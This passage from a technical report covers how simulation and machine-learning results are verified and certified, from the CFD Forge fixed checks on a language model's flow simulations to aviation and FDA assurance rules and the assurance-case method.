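The spar study had no reference solution for its stresses, but *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) had one for a nozzle that accelerates gas to supersonic speed. The paper describes a system in which a language model sets up and runs flow simulations, and the results must pass fixed numerical checks to be accepted. The accepted nozzle simulation gave an exit pressure of 53.14 kilopascals, 1.83% below the 54.13 predicted by one-dimensional theory. The other exit values and the mass flow were closer to the theory.

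A shorter run of the same nozzle, covering one millisecond of flow, ended before the flow had settled. Its mass balance was off by 1.35%, against a limit of 0.1%, so it failed the checks and was not accepted until it had continued to six milliseconds. An engineer who looked only at agreement with theory would have preferred the shorter run, because it matched the theory even better, to within 0.7% at the exit.

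In another session, the user asked whether a result depended on the mesh. The model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells and, when both solutions passed their checks, proposed accepting the result. The system rejected the proposal because nobody had set a limit on how much the result could change, such as Tan's 5% tolerance.

Fixed checks can also be wrong. One classified a routine start-up message as a fatal error and rejected a good run. Rejecting a good run is safer than accepting a bad one, but the error shows that the checks need testing as well as the AI.

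Oza and colleagues also had the language model judge recorded simulations without the results of the checks. They had planted 13 faults that were visible in the evidence it received, and it accepted 12 of them in all three repeats, including a run marked as unfinished. When the checks determined the verdict, the system accepted none. The comparison somewhat favours the checks, because the faults altered quantities that the checks measure, and the model was a small, fast one given different instructions. But a simple rule without a language model reached the same verdicts as the full system, which supports Tan's decision to leave evaluating the spar's stresses to a conventional program.

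## What do certification rules ask of AI-generated results?

The program that Claude wrote for the spar study was a design tool that no aircraft would carry, while a neural network for collision avoidance runs during the flight. Certification rules treat the two differently because engineers can check a design tool's output before anyone relies on it. The network's output takes effect at once, so the manufacturer has to produce evidence about the network in advance.

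### Tools whose output engineers check

Aviation software has some of the most detailed rules for tools. Under the standard DO-178C, a manufacturer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to show that engineers can rely on the tool for a stated purpose. Tan notes that the required level depends on the tool's potential impact and on the level of the software it supports. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. Tool qualification levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

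| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other steps | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A language model that writes flight code belongs in the first row. Qualifying it for level A software would require a precise statement of what the model does for every permitted input, which nobody can write. But the manufacturer doesn't have to qualify the model if engineers give its code all the reviews and tests they would give a colleague's code.

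In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes the same view of AI tools in general. It says a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without this verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Engineers then have to trust the check instead of the tool. If the AI also supplies a proof, and a proof checker replaces some of the tests, the checker belongs in the second or third row, so it needs only tool level 4 or 5, even for level A software. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, allows such proofs if the manufacturer can justify that the method is sound.

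Full verification is practical only for some outputs. A program can compare every dimension of a generated spar with its specification. But to verify a stress predicted by a surrogate model, engineers would usually have to run the trusted finite-element solver, which cancels the time the surrogate saves. An unqualified surrogate is therefore best suited to searching through candidate designs, with engineers then running the solver on the one selected.

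Outside software, the rules for tools are less developed. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, is the agency's most detailed published guidance on surrogates. In it, EASA says that some domains may have no guidance on software assurance and that it plans to link surrogate models to DO-330 in a later issue. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show AI-based tools as a separate strand of work in a phase that runs until 2027.

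### How much evidence does a simulation need?

ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for models of medical devices, ties the amount of evidence a model needs to the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how much the model influences a decision relative to other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. If engineers will also break ten brackets on a test rig, the simulation has little influence and a modest mesh study may be enough. If the simulation is the only evidence for a part whose failure could kill, they need much more evidence. The standard sets no numerical limit on error, and engineers must choose and justify their own goals for each kind of evidence.

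Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a scoring scheme in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007). Assessors rate a simulation from level 0 to level 3 on each of six elements: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty. Level 0 is for low-stakes early studies, level 1 is for design support, level 2 is for supporting the qualification of a high-consequence system, and level 3 is for qualification or certification decisions based on the simulation itself.

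The scores describe the quality of the evidence, so a model with high scores can still be too inaccurate for its purpose. The scheme also recommends reporting the lowest and highest scores with any average. A simulation with scores of 2, 2, 3, 2, 0 and 1 averages 1.7, which hides that nobody has validated it.

A trained network fits this scheme badly. For the top score in code verification, engineers have to measure the order of convergence of all important algorithms, but networks have no general convergence rate to compare it with. ASME's undated page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* names a subcommittee on the verification and validation of machine learning, VVUQ 70, but lists no published or upcoming standards from it. Engineers therefore appear to have no ASME standard written for learned models.

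EASA has two objectives specifically for surrogates. The applicant, the company seeking approval, must record how accurate the reference model is, and must identify and reduce the additional uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. If the surrogate's output becomes the official result, its accuracy should match the credibility of the physics-based model, or the applicant must compensate for the difference. EASA generally wants real-world test data, but lets applicants test surrogates entirely on data from the reference model. The first objective matters a great deal in that case, because such a test can't reveal the reference model's own error.

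### Learning assurance for a component that flies

Aviation standards prescribe a development process for ordinary software, and the process becomes stricter as the software level rises. They do not require manufacturers to calculate the software's failure rate, which testing could not establish for the most critical functions. Engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement and test it. Such tracing doesn't work for a trained network because nobody chose its individual weights to meet particular requirements.

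EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which aims to show that a trained model behaves as intended and also performs well on cases it has not seen. The conventional process is usually drawn as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and tests leading back up. EASA draws a W to make room for data and training:

1. Engineers write the component's requirements and define its operating domain.
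2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of model and train it.
4. They verify the trained model on the test set.
5. They convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify that program, install it in the component, and test the component in its system.
7. They confirm that the data and tests covered the operating domain.

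The sixth step exists because a proof or test result for the trained network may not hold for the program that runs. EASA expects applicants to need formal methods, or something similar, to show that converting the network into that program preserved the required properties. It also notes that existing guidance does not cover the unpredictable timing of graphics processors.

The operating domain is a list of parameters and their permitted ranges. For a camera used to detect runways, these might include altitude, brightness and blur, and the permitted blur might depend on the brightness. The aircraft has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. Experts review whether the list is correct and complete. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA gives developers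 no further guidance on how to define the domain.

EASA suggests checking a dataset's completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. Statistical tests can then compare the distribution of a simple parameter, such as altitude, with its expected distribution. These methods are not enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

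For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data point with the other two sets. Read literally, this rule would allow the bracket benchmark described earlier, in which nearly every test shape also appears in training under a different load. Engineers who want to know how a network handles new shapes have to keep the test shapes out of the other two sets.

Applicants also have to evaluate performance for all pairs of operating parameters. If ten parameters are each divided into ten ranges, there are 4,500 pairs of ranges from different parameters, compared with ten billion combinations of all ten. Evaluating only pairs is feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens together.

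EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but limited so far to small regions around individual inputs. This is fair for proofs about image classifiers but too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, since verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over much larger regions.

### Obligations that no present method meets

One of EASA's objectives is that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits how much worse a model performs in use than it did in development. The concept paper gives a classical example, in which the gap G between the two error rates satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

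G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n].

Here n is the number of training examples. The VC dimension d is the largest number of examples that models of this type could sort into two classes in every possible way. If d is 10,000, which is small for a modern network, then with 100,000 training examples, the gap could be as large as 0.55 at 95% confidence. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training cases could be wrong on 56% of cases in use. Reducing the maximum gap to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

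EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. For now, it suggests bounds from a large separate test set, such as the zero-failure bound. Aviation rules allow a "major" failure, one that might noticeably increase the crew's workload, at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the network alone could cause such a failure, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to show that it meets this limit. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could collect that many in one year, but not before certification.

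The test-based bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the conditions in use. For camera images, an applicant can calculate a usable bound, but no method can prove this main assumption.

EASA also wants confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. In ordinary software, engineers check for this by looking for code that they can't trace to a requirement, but they can't trace a network's weights in this way. EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent enough. It asks for explanations of the network's behaviour as further support, but researchers are still working on methods for producing them.

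### What is in force and what is still a draft

None of this is binding yet. Issue 02 is not definitive guidance, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In November 2025, the agency proposed a set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, which it says respond to the EU's AI Act and should eventually support AI in all aviation domains. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for each domain.

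In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and automation that works without a person present. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its assurance level reduced by one under the proposal, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

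Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Tan still called it a draft in October 2026, and EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the committee, *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, the target was June 2026 and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

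According to the same slides, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Manufacturers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for a level above C, so they could not use it for a learned component whose failure alone could bring down an aircraft. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue. A supporting document with worked use cases is due in June 2027.

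### How a medical regulator approaches the problem

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approach on the two-part view of risk in V&V 40. Its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models built on physics or physiology and excludes standalone machine-learning models. For drugs, the FDA addressed machine-learning models in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*.

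Under the draft, a company would state the question, define the model's role in answering it, and rate the risk. It would then plan, gather and document the evidence, and decide whether the model is adequate. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone selects the trial participants who can safely go home instead of staying under observation. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the company needs strong evidence. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of a drug are. The company also tests a sample of vials before release, which reduces the model's influence, much as checking a design tool's output reduces the need to trust the tool.

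If the evidence proves too weak, the company can add other evidence, narrow the model's role or give up the model. EASA sets out a long list of objectives for every applicant, whereas the FDA encourages companies to agree on a plan with the agency early. The rules also differ in how they use mathematics:

| Rules | Mathematical evidence they can use | Where they rely on process or judgement |
|---|---|---|
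| DO-178C, DO-330, DO-333 | Proofs from a sound method | Review of requirements, prescribed development steps |
| ASME V&V 20 and V&V 40 | Estimates of numerical error, validation uncertainty | Acceptable error, relevance of the tests |
| Sandia's maturity model | Observed convergence, measured uncertainty | Peer review, choice of the level needed |
| EASA learning assurance | Test-based bounds, statistical tests of data, local proofs | Completeness of the data and the operating domain |
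| FDA draft on AI | Performance on independent data, with its uncertainty | Risk rating, adequacy for the intended role |

None of these rules requires an a posteriori error bound or a worst-case proof about a network, although an applicant could offer either as evidence.

### Joining proofs, tests and judgement

An assurance case connects such different kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. At the top is a claim, for instance that the bracket will not break under a single load in service. Its authors divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly:

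- The load in service never exceeds 10 kilonewtons. Flight measurements support this.
- At that load, the calculated peak stress is 180 MPa. A mesh study and a verified program support this.
- The real stress is at most 25 MPa above the calculated one. Tests on similar brackets support this.
- The metal can carry 250 MPa. Material tests support this.

Arithmetic connects the claims, since 180 + 25 is less than 250. Somebody still has to judge whether the tested brackets were similar enough and whether the list is complete. If the bracket corrodes, the top claim could be false even if all the tests were accurate. Developers of learned components can build such a case by following AMLAS (2021), a published procedure that Tan lists among the existing approaches.

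### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it. Leveson wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

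The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

In 2021 Bloomfield and Rushby responded to this kind of criticism with Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building and reviewing cases. Reviewers search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the bracket, one defeater would be that the load cell on the test rig reads 11% too high. The team making the case has to refute each defeater, change the design or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining risk that somebody accepts. The case counts as finished only when no credible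 doubt remains that could change the decision.

The method also weighs evidence by how likely it would be if the claim were false. All five of Dovelos's faulty programs passed a mesh study. If faulty programs usually pass, a pass is weak evidence that the program is right, however convincing it looks in a report. If instead nearly all correct programs but only 5% of faulty ones pass a test with a manufactured solution, a correct program is about 20 times as likely to pass as a faulty one.

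Bias can also affect the choice of test. To avoid this bias, EASA recommends setting the requirements for a statistical check of the data before choosing the technique. Engineers can set acceptance criteria in advance for the same reason, as Tan did for the spar.

This answers Leveson's objection only if the reviewers are independent enough to want to find faults and know enough to recognise them. Even then, they may not think to raise the doubt that matters, just as Tan did not foresee the high flange stress at the loaded end of the spar.
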